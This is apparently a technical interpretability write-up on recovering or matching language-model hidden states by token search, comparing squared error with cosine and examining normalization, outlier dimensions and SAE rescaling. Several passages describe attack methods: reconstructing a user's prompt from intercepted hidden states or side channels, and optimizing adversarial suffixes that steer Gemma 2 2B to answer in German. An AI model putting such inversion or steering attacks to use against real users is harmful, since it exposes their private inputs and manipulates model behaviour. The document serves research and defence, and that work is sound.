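SIPIT recovered every 20-token prompt in GPT-2 Small, while SODA recovered almost no random ten-token prompts in the same model. Most of SIPIT's prompts were ordinary sentences, which are also easier for SODA, so the comparison isn't exact. On text like TinyStories-33M's training data, SODA's overall recovery rate rose to 95.7 percent, and with 100 starting points it recovered some sentences of up to 17 tokens. Still, knowing the earlier states clearly makes the problem much easier.

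SODA recovered the first and last tokens of a prompt more often than those in the middle. The last token probably has the most direct influence on the next prediction, but Skapars and colleagues don't know why the first is also easy to recover. A fluency penalty helped slightly with natural text but lowered the recovery rate for random prompts from 79.5 to 75.3 percent, as expected, since random prompts aren't fluent.

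Whenever SODA reached zero error with access to the logits, the text it found was the original prompt. Researchers have to specify the prompt's length in advance, and SODA never reported a match in tests with the wrong length. A failed search is harder to interpret, because the prompt may have a different length or the search may have missed it.

Another approach is to train a network, usually with a goal short of exact recovery. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a decoder trained on 2.68 million examples to reconstruct a prompt's meaning from one hidden state of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Such a decoder can learn which prompts are likely, whereas a token search has to find the particular words. Fewer states make the task harder for trained networks too. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues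 (2025) found that their trained models reconstructed inputs accurately from the states at all positions but less accurately from a single state.

### What a full match tells an interpreter

A full match identifies the text that produced the hidden state. This is useful to someone who has the state but not the text, such as an attacker who intercepts data between two servers. A researcher trying to understand the model usually has the text already, so they learn nothing new by recovering it.

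A full match also doesn't show which parts of the vector matter. Because different prompts produce different states, every detail of a prompt must leave at least a small trace in the state, even if it has no noticeable effect on what the model does next. The theorem also applies to an untrained model with random weights, so recovering the prompt doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the text.

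Li and colleagues found a related problem with methods that use one language model to describe another's activations in words. They asked questions such as which currency a country uses, and compared answers based on the activations with answers from a model that saw only the original text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the better of the two activation methods and the model that saw only the text both averaged 64 percent. They also reconstructed the text from the activations at all positions and answered from the reconstruction, which worked about as well for most types of question. A description of a hidden state that seems insightful may therefore contain only what a reader could learn from the prompt.

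To find out what a state represents, it can be more useful to ask which other texts produce a similar one. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, define this set of texts as

$$B_\epsilon(h^*) = \{x : D(h(x), h^*) \le \epsilon\}$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. If every text in the set has the same subject but they differ in everything else, the state mainly represents the subject.

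One experiment used a small transformer trained to count how often a letter occurs in a string. For a string with three occurrences of "g", the state partway through the first layer was close to those of strings with three or four. After the feed-forward block, only strings with three remained close, so the block had made the count more distinct. At a later position in the next layer, strings with three of some other letter were also close, which shows that the state still encoded the count but had mostly lost the letter's identity. Searching for an exact match would have returned the original string in all three places, without showing these changes.

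The method depends on a representative sample of the set. Huang and colleagues trained a separate decoder to generate varied examples and checked each one against the original model. A token search normally returns a single text, and one near match isn't enough to tell which of its similarities to the original are important. Running the search many times would help, but the results might still favour the kinds of text that are easiest to find. Choosing the threshold also takes judgement, since the researchers adjusted $\epsilon$ until the examples showed coherent concepts.

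### Partial matches

A token search that stops with some error left has no guarantee like the one for a full match. The text it returns could be the original with one word changed, or it could be unrelated. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the same point about unrestricted inputs, which can be generated to approximate a model's outputs without resembling the original input at all.

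A small error proves that the text is the original only if every other possible prompt has a state farther from the target. A researcher who has the states at every position can check this one token at a time, but with only the last state there are far too many prompts to check. An error that is small compared with the length of $h^*$ may still be weak evidence that the text is the original, because different texts can have nearly identical states and a few very large coordinates can account for most of a vector's length.

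A partial match can still reproduce the behaviour the researcher wants. Akar's targets are hidden states with a steering vector added, so an exact match may not exist. In the experiments that searched for one suffix to make a model answer many prompts in German, the error fell quickly at first but changed little after about 100 of the 250 steps. Even so, the final suffix made Gemma 2 2B answer in German for 90 percent of the training prompts and 73.3 percent of new ones.

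The remaining squared error was a poor guide to how well a suffix worked. In another version of the experiment, GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as readable text halfway through the search, which then continued from the rewritten suffix. The rate on new prompts rose to 96.7 percent, although Akar saw no significant change in the final error. Perhaps readable instructions carry over better to new prompts, or the rewrite moved the search to a more useful region.

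## Squared error against cosine as the distance

Squared error compares two hidden states coordinate by coordinate, while cosine similarity compares only their directions. An exact match is optimal under both, but the choice between them determines which partial matches rank highest and affects the path the search takes towards an exact one.

### Length and angle

Let $r$ and $r^*$ be the lengths of the current state $h$ and the target $h^*$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. Multiplying out the squared error gives

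$$\lVert h-h^*\rVert^2 = r^2 + r^{*2} - 2rr^*\cos\theta = (r-r^*)^2 + 2rr^*(1-\cos\theta)$$

The first term of the last expression penalizes a difference in length, and the second mainly penalizes a difference in angle. If both vectors are first rescaled to length 1, the length term disappears:

$$\left\lVert \frac{h}{r}-\frac{h^*}{r^*}\right\rVert^2 = 1 + 1 - 2\cos\theta = 2(1-\cos\theta)$$

For unit-length vectors, minimizing squared error is the same as maximizing cosine similarity. More generally, the two measures can rank candidates differently only when the candidates' states differ in length.

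For example, take the target $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and two candidates:

| Candidate | Length | Cosine | Length term | Angle term | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 10 | 1.00 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| (4, 3) | 5 | 0.96 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Cosine ranks $(6, 8)$ above $(4, 3)$ because it points in exactly the same direction as the target, although it is twice as long. Squared error ranks $(4, 3)$ first by a wide margin. If the researcher wants to match what the next block receives, $(6, 8)$ is the better choice, because normalization removes the extra length. If the aim is to recover the original text, cosine leaves out useful evidence, because a wrong length is a sign that the text is wrong.

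Squared error also has a bias towards short states. For a fixed positive cosine, the error is lowest when the candidate's length $r$ equals $r^*\cos\theta$, which is shorter than the target's length $r^*$. Suppose the target has length 100. A candidate with length 100 and a cosine of 0.3 has an error of 14,000. Another with length 30 and a cosine of 0.2 has an error of 9,700, so the search selects it even though it is less aligned. A search that maximizes a projection has the opposite bias, since it can raise its score by making the state longer.

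### The two gradients

The gradient of the negative squared error is $2(h^*-h)$, which points straight from the current state to the target. For cosine, the quotient rule gives

$$\nabla_h\cos\theta = \frac{h^*}{rr^*} - \frac{(h\cdot h^*)\,h}{r^3r^*} = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{h^*}{r^*} - \cos\theta\,\frac{h}{r}\right)$$

Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, use this formula to study how image models train. The gradient has size $\sin\theta/r$ and is always at right angles to $h$, so it has no component along $h$ that would lengthen or shorten the state. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) contrasts this with the gradient of a dot product, which can change both direction and length.

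The squared-error gradient contains the cosine gradient as one of its parts:

$$2(h^*-h) = 2rr^*\,\nabla_h\cos\theta + 2(r^*\cos\theta - r)\,\frac{h}{r}$$

The positive factor $2rr^*$ doesn't affect how GCG ranks tokens, so for a single hidden state, any difference between the two sets of candidate lists comes from the second term, which concerns length. At $(4, 3)$ in the example, the squared-error gradient is $(-2, 2)$ and the cosine gradient is about $(-0.034, 0.045)$. The two gradients differ greatly in size but point in similar directions. At $(6, 8)$, the cosine gradient is zero, while the squared-error gradient is $(-6, -8)$, which shortens the state.

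The factor $1/r$ in the cosine gradient matters more when a search adds up scores from several layers or positions, because longer states then contribute less to the total gradient. Squared error instead gives longer states more weight, so the same percentage error counts sixteen times as much at a layer where the state is four times as long. A sum of squared errors over four layers, like the one Akar used, can therefore depend mostly on the layer with the longest states.

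Draganov and colleagues also show that long vectors slow down training with cosine as the distance. With a fixed learning rate, doubling the vectors' length divides the upper limit on one step's improvement by four. GCG doesn't have this problem because it has no learning rate and replaces a whole token at a time, whatever the size of the gradient.

### Scale and the fluency penalty

Cosine lies between −1 and 1, whereas squared error has no upper limit. This matters a lot when the score includes a fluency penalty. The average cross-entropy of ordinary 12-token passages has a standard deviation of about 1.1. With a penalty weight of 1, lowering a prompt's cross-entropy by that much improves the score more than raising its cosine from 0 to 1, so the search would probably return fluent text that has little to do with the target.

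If the search uses squared error and both states have length 100, raising the cosine from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the error from 10,000 to 9,800. This drop of 200 outweighs the same improvement in fluency even at a penalty weight of 10, the highest that Thompson and colleagues used in EPO. The fluency penalty would have almost no effect until the search was very close to the target.

The effect of a penalty weight also depends on whether the code sums or averages the squared differences. In a model with 5,120 coordinates, the gain of 200 in squared error becomes about 0.04 in MSE. Two researchers who both say they minimized "the squared distance" with a penalty weight of 1 could therefore get text of very different fluency. One solution is to divide the squared error by $r^{*2}$. For states of equal length, this gives $2(1-\cos\theta)$, so the score has a similar scale to cosine and penalty weights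 are easier to compare.

Multiplying the whole score by a positive constant has no effect on GCG if there is no fluency penalty. Searches that adjust continuous vectors can be more sensitive to scale. The method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* stops when the MSE falls below 0.0001 and caps the gradient's length at 1. Both numbers would have to change for a different distance. Without the gradient cap and a gradually falling learning rate, the MSE spiked early and the search became erratic.

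### Recovering text from deep layers

In 2025, Dong and colleagues directly compared squared error and cosine distance. They wanted to know whether someone who sees a model's hidden states at every position of a prompt could recover the text. Their methods first search for continuous input vectors that reproduce the hidden states, then choose a token for each vector.

The experiments compared three ways of representing the input. The baseline, Token Selection, assigns a weight to every token in the vocabulary at each position. Embedding Recovery (ER) adjusts the input vectors directly, then picks the tokens with the most similar embeddings. Token Basis Selection (TBS) builds each input vector from a fixed set of basis vectors and applies an arctangent to keep the result from growing too large.

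The first experiment used MSE as the distance and tested 479 short prompts on the 32-layer Llama-2-7B. F1 measures the overlap between the recovered and original tokens, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Layer | Prompts recovered exactly | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Selection | 2 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| ER | 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| ER | 8 | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| TBS | 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| TBS | 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
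| TBS | 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| TBS | 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Recovery generally gets harder with depth, but not always. TBS had a higher F1 at layer 24 than at layer 16, where it often replaced English words with Russian or Korean tokens. Dong and colleagues suspect that the optimization at layer 16 stopped improving too early. A lower learning rate didn't help. ER still found most of the tokens at layer 8 but rarely recovered a whole prompt. On 200 sampled prompts at layer 16, its F1 was only 7.6.

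The paper attributes ER's failure to exploding gradients, which reached about $10^{12}$ at layer 8. With TBS, gradients stayed close to their size in shallow layers. The explanation is plausible, but TBS and ER both adjust one number per coordinate of the input vector, so the arctangent is a more likely reason for the improvement than a smaller search space.

ER's starting point may also contribute. ER begins with input vectors of all zeros, and normalization divides by a vector's size, so a tiny change near zero can greatly change later layers. A token search uses only real embeddings, so its gradients are probably much smaller. Large gradients alone wouldn't matter to GCG, because it uses only their order. But if the gradient also changes rapidly as the input changes, it is a poor predictor of the effect of replacing a whole token.

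### MSE and cosine on long prompts

Dong and colleagues compared the distances by running TBS on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using the 25 longest prompts from each of four datasets, two of medical questions and two of coding problems. Cosine with a low learning rate gave the best results, with an F1 of 97.9 on questions about mental health and 96.7 on the other medical set. TBS did not recover any of these long prompts exactly with either distance.

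With MSE, the same learning rate of 0.0001 gave an F1 of 90.6 on the mental health questions. Other settings mattered about as much as the distance. Raising the learning rate to 0.0005 lowered F1 to 78.5, but using a different set of basis vectors at that rate raised it to 95.0. Cosine still outperformed every MSE run, though better tuning of the MSE search might have closed the gap.

Some of the remaining errors came from choosing tokens after the search. In one prompt, the method returned "boyfriend" instead of "friend" because the embedding of "boyfriend" was closest to the recovered vector, while that of "friend" was third closest. Running the model on the nearest few tokens and comparing their hidden states with the target could have corrected this mistake under either distance.

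The results for Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialized in programming, point the other way. Dong and colleagues tested it on long prompts from the two coding datasets:

| Dataset | Distance | Prompts recovered exactly | Standard error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolcode | MSE | 64% | 7 points | 99.80 |
| Evolcode | cosine | 45% | 11 points | 99.47 |
| CodeparrotApps | MSE | 50% | 7 points | 99.82 |
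| CodeparrotApps | cosine | 40% | 16 points | 99.76 |

MSE recovered more prompts exactly than cosine did, but the standard errors are too large to conclude that it is better. The difference is 19 points on Evolcode, with a combined standard error of about 13, and 10 points on CodeparrotApps, with a standard error of about 17. Both distances recovered nearly every token, so whether a prompt counts as an exact match depends on a few tokens.

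The runs may also have used different numbers of prompts. The standard errors are consistent with about 50 prompts in each MSE run but only about 20 and 10 in the cosine runs. If so, part of the difference between MSE and cosine could come from which prompts each run included. Cosine used more memory in the experiments, which might explain the smaller samples.

Dong and colleagues report that this extra memory grows with the square of the prompt's length, which is puzzling because comparing each position with its own target needs only one cosine per position. Their code may compare every position with every other one, which would make it a different score from the cosine discussed here.

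### Does attention favour cosine?

Dong and colleagues say they expected cosine to be more reliable because attention takes inner products. This is a weak argument, because an inner product depends on length as well as angle, and cosine ignores length. Attention also normalizes hidden states and multiplies them by learned matrices before comparing them, and these matrices can stretch some directions and shrink others. Two states with a high cosine similarity could therefore still produce quite different attention patterns.

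The explanation also fails to account for the Qwen results. Qwen2.5-Coder uses inner products in its attention too, but cosine showed no advantage there.

Normalization is a better argument for cosine, because it leaves a state's length with little effect on the next block. But the goal of the experiment was to recover the text that produced the state, and length could be a useful clue for that even if it matters little to the model's later computation.

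Another possibility is that cosine gives the positions in a long prompt more equal weight. With MSE, a few positions whose states have very large norms can account for most of the total error, and the search may neglect the rest. Such positions can also distort cosine. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one early token pushed the cosine between averaged states to about 1.000 for almost any pair of words.

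These results only partly carry over to token-swap search. The algebra is the same, and states with large norms can still dominate a sum over positions. But a continuous search takes thousands of small steps, so it benefits from a distance whose gradient leads smoothly to the target. GCG tests complete candidate prompts after each gradient estimate, so it can recover from a bad estimate if one of them works. Dong and colleagues also had the hidden states at every position. When only one state is available, cosine can't gain an advantage by weighting positions equally.

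### Newer evidence

The newest comparison within token-swap search comes from Akar, who looked for suffixes that make Gemma 2 2B answer in German. Akar's method, which uses squared error, produced German answers for 86.7 percent of 30 prompts. SSR, an earlier method that uses cosine, reached 40.0 percent when it used only the last prompt token and 53.3 percent when it used the same positions as Akar's method.

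Akar concludes that the cosine objective is weaker than squared error, but the two searches also had different targets. The squared-error search compared the hidden states with the complete states produced by adding the steering vector. SSR compared them with the steering vector alone and aimed for a chosen cosine. SSR constrains only one number at each layer and position, so a state can have the right angle to the "German" direction while losing information about the question. Akar's target specifies all 2,304 coordinates, so it also preserves what the original prompt contributed.

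The gap between 86.7 and 53.3 percent is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 30 prompts. The full target with squared error worked better than the steering direction with cosine, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the target from that of the distance. During some of the squared-error searches, Akar also recorded the cosine between the current states and the full target. Using that cosine as the score, with everything else unchanged, would be a much cleaner test of the distance.

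Continuous search can recover text very accurately with cosine as the distance. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjusted the input vectors for a whole prompt together to minimize cosine distance. They assumed a user's device runs the first few layers of a model and sends the resulting states to a server. For Qwen3-1.7B, their method recovered 99.8 percent of the tokens in general questions and 99.9 percent in medical ones. The lowest recovery rates were about 92 percent, for Falcon3-1B.

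Fan and colleagues justify their approach with the theorem that different prompts almost surely have different hidden states. The theorem doesn't quite cover a cosine of 1, because two states can point in the same direction but have different lengths. A similar proof could probably rule this out for different prompts, and their results suggest it rarely matters. Still, squared error fits the theorem as stated, since an error of zero means the states are identical.

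*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* also gets nearly perfect recovery with MSE, so these experiments don't show that cosine is better. The percentages aren't comparable because that paper used a different model and the last layer. Both distances seem good enough when the states at all positions are available and the search is well tuned.

Badger used the sum of absolute coordinate differences instead of squared error or cosine. Its gradient has the same size in every coordinate that doesn't yet match, whether that coordinate is off by 1 or by 100. Akar suggests trying a distance that is less sensitive to large differences, though Badger's poor results with transformers show that changing the distance isn't enough by itself. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for token search, includes cosine similarity with a target vector and can combine several scores in a weighted sum. A researcher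 could use such a sum to penalize errors in length and angle separately, instead of using the fixed balance between them in squared error.

### Combining cosine with a dot product

Researchers who maximize directions in image models often use a score between cosine and the dot product. A dot product can favour long states that are poorly aligned, while cosine can favour well-aligned states in which the feature is barely active. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) multiplies the two:

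$$S = (h\cdot v)\cos^n\theta = \frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^n}$$

Here $v$ is the direction under study and $n$ controls how much the angle matters. With $n = 0$ the score is an ordinary dot product. In the earlier example, the dot product ranked a state with length 400 and a cosine of 0.1 above one with length 100 and a cosine of 0.3. With $n = 2$ their scores become 0.4 and 2.7, so the better-aligned state ranks higher.

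The gradient shows where the extra emphasis comes from:

$$\nabla_h S = \lVert v\rVert\cos^n\theta\left[(n+1)\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} - n\cos\theta\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\right]$$

The part of the gradient that turns the state towards $v$, relative to the part that lengthens it, is $n+1$ times as large as in the dot product's gradient. *Activation Atlases* reports that emphasizing the angle helped to visualize image features, as did rescaling activation space so that no direction is unusually stretched. The researchers didn't fully understand why.

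In *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) studied which pairs of neurons in an image model could be active together, and in what proportions. They combined the scores because cosine alone could have given them images with the right proportions but very weak activations. They used $n = 4$, tried 60 proportions for each pair, and repeated every search five times. Two neurons that respond to stripes in opposite orientations were very difficult to activate together, but other pairs that rarely occurred together in ordinary images showed no such limit.

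There is no standard value of $n$. The library documented in DEEL-AI's *Feature Visualization* uses a default of 2. If $n$ is odd, a state that points directly away from $v$ gets a positive score, because its dot product and $\cos^n\theta$ are both negative. A search could then maximize the opposite of the intended feature unless the code sets negative cosines to zero.

The combined score could also help a token search that maximizes a direction, but it starts near zero, and this problem is worse for text. In Pythia-12B, the cosine between a random direction and a hidden state is typically about 0.014, so with $n = 4$ the factor $\cos^n\theta$ is about $4\times10^{-8}$. Plain GCG can still rank tokens by their gradients, but in EPO even a very small fluency penalty would determine nearly every choice. Starting with $n = 0$ and raising it once the state is partly aligned would avoid this.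 The combined score would still be unsuitable for matching a complete hidden state, because it keeps rising as the state's norm grows past the target's.

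## Reading the target before or after a normalization layer

Most current language models are "pre-norm", meaning each block reads a normalized copy of the residual stream. A search that targets a hidden state can read either the stream or this copy. Each coordinate of the copy depends on all the others because normalization divides them by a shared value computed from all of them.

Every neuron search reads the residual stream after normalization, because a neuron's input is a projection of the normalized stream. SAEs and probes usually read the stream before normalization, when its vectors still have their original length.

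In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) swapped either the directions or the lengths of hidden states between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths. Length still has some influence because later blocks add their outputs to the unnormalized stream, and the same output changes the direction of a long state less than that of a short one.

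### The Jacobian of RMSNorm

Let $\rho$ be the root mean square of the state's $d$ coordinates, so that $\rho = \lVert h\rVert/\sqrt d$. Leaving out the learned gain $\gamma$ for now, RMSNorm returns $y_i = h_i/\rho$. A change in coordinate $h_j$ affects $y_i$ directly if $i=j$, and always affects it through $\rho$. Since $\partial\rho/\partial h_j = h_j/(d\rho)$, the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial h_j} = \frac{\delta_{ij}}{\rho} - \frac{h_i h_j}{d\rho^3} \qquad\text{or}\qquad J = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(I - \frac{hh^\top}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right)$$

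where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. The matrix in brackets removes the part of any change that points along $h$ itself, because making a state longer or shorter doesn't alter its normalized version. The factor $1/\rho$ then shrinks whatever is left, and shrinks it more for longer states.

Real implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) include it in their derivation in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* and find that a change along $h$ then keeps a fraction $\epsilon/\rho^2$ of its size, which is negligible for ordinary states. LayerNorm also removes a second direction. Everett (2026) shows in *Transforming Rank* that subtracting the mean cancels any change that adds the same amount to every coordinate.

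The factor $1/\rho$ approximately holds in a trained model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* removed large coordinates from a hidden state one at a time and measured the gradient that came back through the normalization. The gradient's length multiplied by $\rho$ stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. In a search with a single target and no fluency penalty, this factor has no effect on GCG's candidate lists. With a fluency penalty, a longer state reduces the target's influence on which tokens enter the lists.

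The direction that normalization removes from the gradient usually matters little at the start of a search, because its share of the gradient equals the cosine between $h$ and the target direction, which is close to zero for a random target direction. Ignoring the normalization layer's gains, reading the target before or after normalization should therefore give almost the same candidate list. The two searches can still diverge quickly because GCG chooses among the candidates by their actual scores.

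### Raising a feature by shrinking everything else

Take a state with four coordinates, $(2, 6, 0, 0)$, in which the first coordinate is the feature under study. One token swap would produce candidate A and another would produce candidate B:

| State | Feature before normalization | $\rho$ | Feature after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (2, 6, 0, 0) | 2 | 3.16 | 0.63 |
| A: (3, 6, 0, 0) | 3 | 3.35 | 0.89 |
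| B: (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

A scores higher before normalization, 3 to 2, but B scores higher afterward, 1.41 to 0.89, even though the feature has not grown. B's advantage comes entirely from its second coordinate, which is 2 compared with A's 6 and so makes the divisor smaller.

The gradient only partly captures this. For the normalized feature at the starting state it is about $(0.28, -0.09, 0, 0)$, so lowering the second coordinate somewhat raises the predicted gain. The gradient predicts a gain of 0.28 for A, close to the true 0.26. For B it predicts 0.38, about half of the true 0.78, because the division has a growing effect as $\rho$ falls. A token that shrinks the rest of the state may therefore rank too low on GCG's lists.

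A search can raise a neuron's activation in the same way. The prompt it returns may contain no more of what the neuron detects than the starting prompt did, only less of what drives the other coordinates. The measurement is still correct, since the block receives a larger value and the neuron activates more strongly. But anyone who reads the prompt as a list of things the neuron responds to would be misled.

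The incentive reverses when the feature starts out negative. Changing the state from $(-2, 2, 0, 0)$ to $(-2, 6, 0, 0)$ raises the normalized feature from −1.41 to −0.63. A search can therefore improve a negative score by increasing unrelated components of the state, then reduce them once the feature turns positive.

Reading after normalization also caps the score, whereas a raw projection has no upper limit. A single normalized coordinate can't exceed $\sqrt d$, which is 2 in this example, and even the tiny state $(0.01, 0, 0, 0)$ reaches it.

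The simplest safeguard is to record both the raw projection and $\rho$ at the start and end of a run. The text added more of the feature if the raw projection doubled while $\rho$ barely moved, but it removed something else from the activation if $\rho$ halved while the raw projection stayed the same.

A researcher can also stop the gradient from favoring tokens that shrink the state. Everett describes a "detached" rescaling, which divides by $\rho$ but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. In the example, the gradient becomes $(0.32, 0, 0, 0)$, so it no longer favors lowering the second coordinate. Everett used this to study how networks train, but in GCG it would fill the candidate lists with tokens that raise the feature itself. This wouldn't be enough alone, because B would still win in the forward passes if it happened to be among the candidates. Picking the winner by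 the raw projection would fix that, but would again favor long states.

### Learned gains as weights

After dividing by $\rho$, the normalization layer multiplies each coordinate by its learned gain $\gamma_i$. A projection of the result onto $w$ is

$$w\cdot\left(\gamma\odot\frac{h}{\rho}\right) = \frac{(\gamma\odot w)\cdot h}{\rho}$$

so the direction $w$ after normalization corresponds to $\gamma\odot w$ before it. Someone who takes a neuron's input weights and projects the raw stream onto them, without multiplying by the gains, is measuring a different direction from the one the neuron reads.

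For a whole-state target, the gains turn squared error into a weighted distance:

$$\sum_i \gamma_i^2\left(\frac{h_i}{\rho}-\frac{h^*_i}{\rho^*}\right)^2$$

where $\rho^*$ is the root mean square of the target state $h^*$. A coordinate with a gain of 2 counts four times as much as one with a gain of 1, and a coordinate with a gain of 0.1 counts a hundredth as much. If every gain were 1, minimizing this distance would be the same as maximizing cosine similarity.

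The $\gamma_i^2$ weights can depend on how someone loaded the model. Sun and colleagues point out that a linear layer follows every RMSNorm in Llama-style models, so that layer's weight matrix can absorb the gains without changing what the model computes. This leaves neuron activations unchanged but removes the $\gamma_i^2$ factors from the squared error between two normalized states. Each layer also normalizes twice, once for attention and once for the feed-forward block, with separate gains. "Layer 12, after normalization" can therefore refer to at least three different targets.

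The gains are only a rough guide to which coordinates the model uses, because the next matrix can discard a coordinate with a large gain or amplify one with a small gain.

### Outlier-driven rescaling

The shrinking in the A-and-B example also happens in trained models, according to Qiu, Huang and colleagues (January 2026). In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, they studied outlier dimensions, which are coordinates that stay unusually large at nearly all tokens. They argue that models use these coordinates to control the size of the others. A larger outlier raises $\rho$, so the other coordinates come out of the normalization smaller.

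Suppose one outlier has a size equal to a share $s$ of the state's length. The normalized state always has a root mean square of 1 before the gains, and the other coordinates contribute only $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ of it. If the outlier's own gain is at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest gain in the layer, the output satisfies

$$\mathrm{rms}(\mathrm{output}) \le \gamma_{\max}\sqrt{(1-s^2)+\varepsilon^2 s^2}$$

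With a tiny $\varepsilon$, this limit is 0.44 times the largest gain when $s = 0.9$, and 0.14 times when $s = 0.99$.

An outlier dimension increases the normalization layer's divisor, but a small gain then almost removes that dimension from the block's input. In one case, the gain on an outlier dimension was about 0.006, while most gains were close to 1. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, coordinate 304 was large at every token, and its gain fell as low as 0.004.

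Qiu and colleagues also trained models with altered normalization to test whether the outliers were useful. Their standard 2-billion-parameter model reached a peak activation of about 6,000. When they replaced normalization with a function that treats each coordinate separately, so that no coordinate could rescale another, the peak fell to 73. The final loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216, and training worked only at a much lower learning rate. Keeping normalization but capping activations at 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006, and a cap of 100 made training fail.

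They then added a small learned gate after each normalization layer to give models another way to rescale. With this gate, the most extreme gain in the 24.6-billion-parameter model was 0.73 instead of 0.004. This is good evidence that the tiny gains exist to suppress outliers that the model needs only for rescaling. The paper doesn't explain why models need the rescaling.

A token search can therefore find text that strengthens many features at once by weakening one coordinate. If a swap cuts the outlier to about 30 percent of its value, its share of the squared norm, $s$, falls from 0.99 to 0.90, and every other normalized coordinate roughly triples. A neuron's input would also roughly triple, apart from any bias and the outlier's own contribution. One way to check for this is to measure the inputs to a hundred unrelated neurons in the same layer, before the nonlinearity. If those have also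 tripled in size, the search has probably found text that changes the normalization divisor and reveals little about the target.

Squared error on the raw stream and cosine without the gains both give an outlier coordinate its full weight. When the gains are applied, a coordinate with a gain of 0.006 has a weight of only 0.000036, so a mismatch there has little effect on the search.

### Depth and the final normalization

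The raw stream tends to get longer as it passes through a pre-norm model. In networks with random weights, Everett finds that its length grows roughly as the square root of depth, because each block adds a vector of similar size in a nearly unrelated direction. By this rule, a state is twice as long after block 16 as after block 4, so a raw projection of 20 at the later point represents the same alignment as 10 at the earlier one. Trained models can depart from the rule, but a penalty weight chosen for raw scores in an early layer may be far too weak in a late one. Scores taken after normalization are easier to compare across layers.

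When a search adds up squared errors from several layers, growth at this rate would make later layers count only moderately more than earlier ones. With layers 10, 14, 18 and 22, which Akar used for Gemma 2 2B, the last would count about 2.2 times as much as the first. A larger imbalance would need a cause other than steady growth.

Some models normalize in additional places. The original transformer normalized the stream after every block, which kept the stream's length from growing across blocks. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) lists OLMo-2 and Gemma 3 among the models that normalize a feed-forward block's output before adding it to the stream. In these models, a neuron's contribution to the stream depends on how active the other neurons in its block are. Doubling a neuron's activation through search may not double its contribution, and once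 the neuron dominates the block's output, further increases have almost no effect on the stream.

The choice is clearer at the last layer, where the length of the hidden state has no effect on the prediction apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$. This is because the model computes its logits from a normalized copy of that state, and no later block adds to the stream. The states $(2, 6, 0, 0)$ and $(4, 12, 0, 0)$ give the same probabilities for every token, but the second scores twice as high on a raw projection onto the first coordinate. A search meant to change what the model predicts should therefore read the state after the final normalization, or use the logits directly. For recovering a prompt, the state before normalization is more informative because it still includes the length.

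Which state counts as the last also matters. Many models carry a few extremely large values at certain tokens through their middle layers, and Sun and colleagues found that one or a few late blocks cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, block 62 of 64 does this, in the second-to-last layer. In Llama 3 8B, the last block does it, so the hidden state one layer before the end still contains the extreme values and the final one does not. Software can add to the confusion by applying the final normalization to the last state it returns but not to the earlier ones.

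### SAEs trained on rescaled states

Many researchers rescale hidden states before they train an SAE on them. A search has to apply the same rescaling, or it will score something other than the latent it is supposed to maximize. How much damage a mismatch does depends on the kind of rescaling:

| Rescaling during training | Effect of feeding in raw states during a search |
|---|---|
| none | correct scores |
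| one constant factor for all states | same ranking of prompts by pre-activation, but latents switch on at the wrong point |
| each state by its own mean and standard deviation | different ranking of prompts, with an advantage for longer states |

A constant factor is relatively harmless because it multiplies $e_i\cdot h$ equally for every prompt. Some researchers remove the problem before release. For example, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) builds the mean and scale of its training data into the SAE's weights, so users can feed in raw states.

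*ScopeSAE* (2026) rescales each state separately because it trains one SAE on states from several layers, which can differ greatly in scale. A latent in such an SAE depends only on the direction of the state after the mean is subtracted, so a search can raise the latent by shrinking the rest of the state, as it can with a neuron. If the search feeds in raw states by mistake, a state with four times the norm scores about four times as high for the same alignment.

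This mistake can be hard to notice. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that rescaling a state multiplies every latent's pre-activation by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. If the biases are small, a TopK SAE would select mostly the same latents either way, and the output would look normal. But a search compares one latent across many prompts, and those comparisons would be wrong.

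The *olmo 3 7b think saes* release includes both raw and layer-normalized SAEs for layers 7 and 15. At layer 15, the two SAEs in each pair have the same number of latents. An SAE's apparent quality also depends on whether it is measured on raw or normalized states. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, which normalize each state. They compared the unexplained share of all variation with the unexplained share of variation outside the most dominant direction. For one SAE, the second share was 10.9 times the first on raw states, but 1.03 times the first on normalized states.

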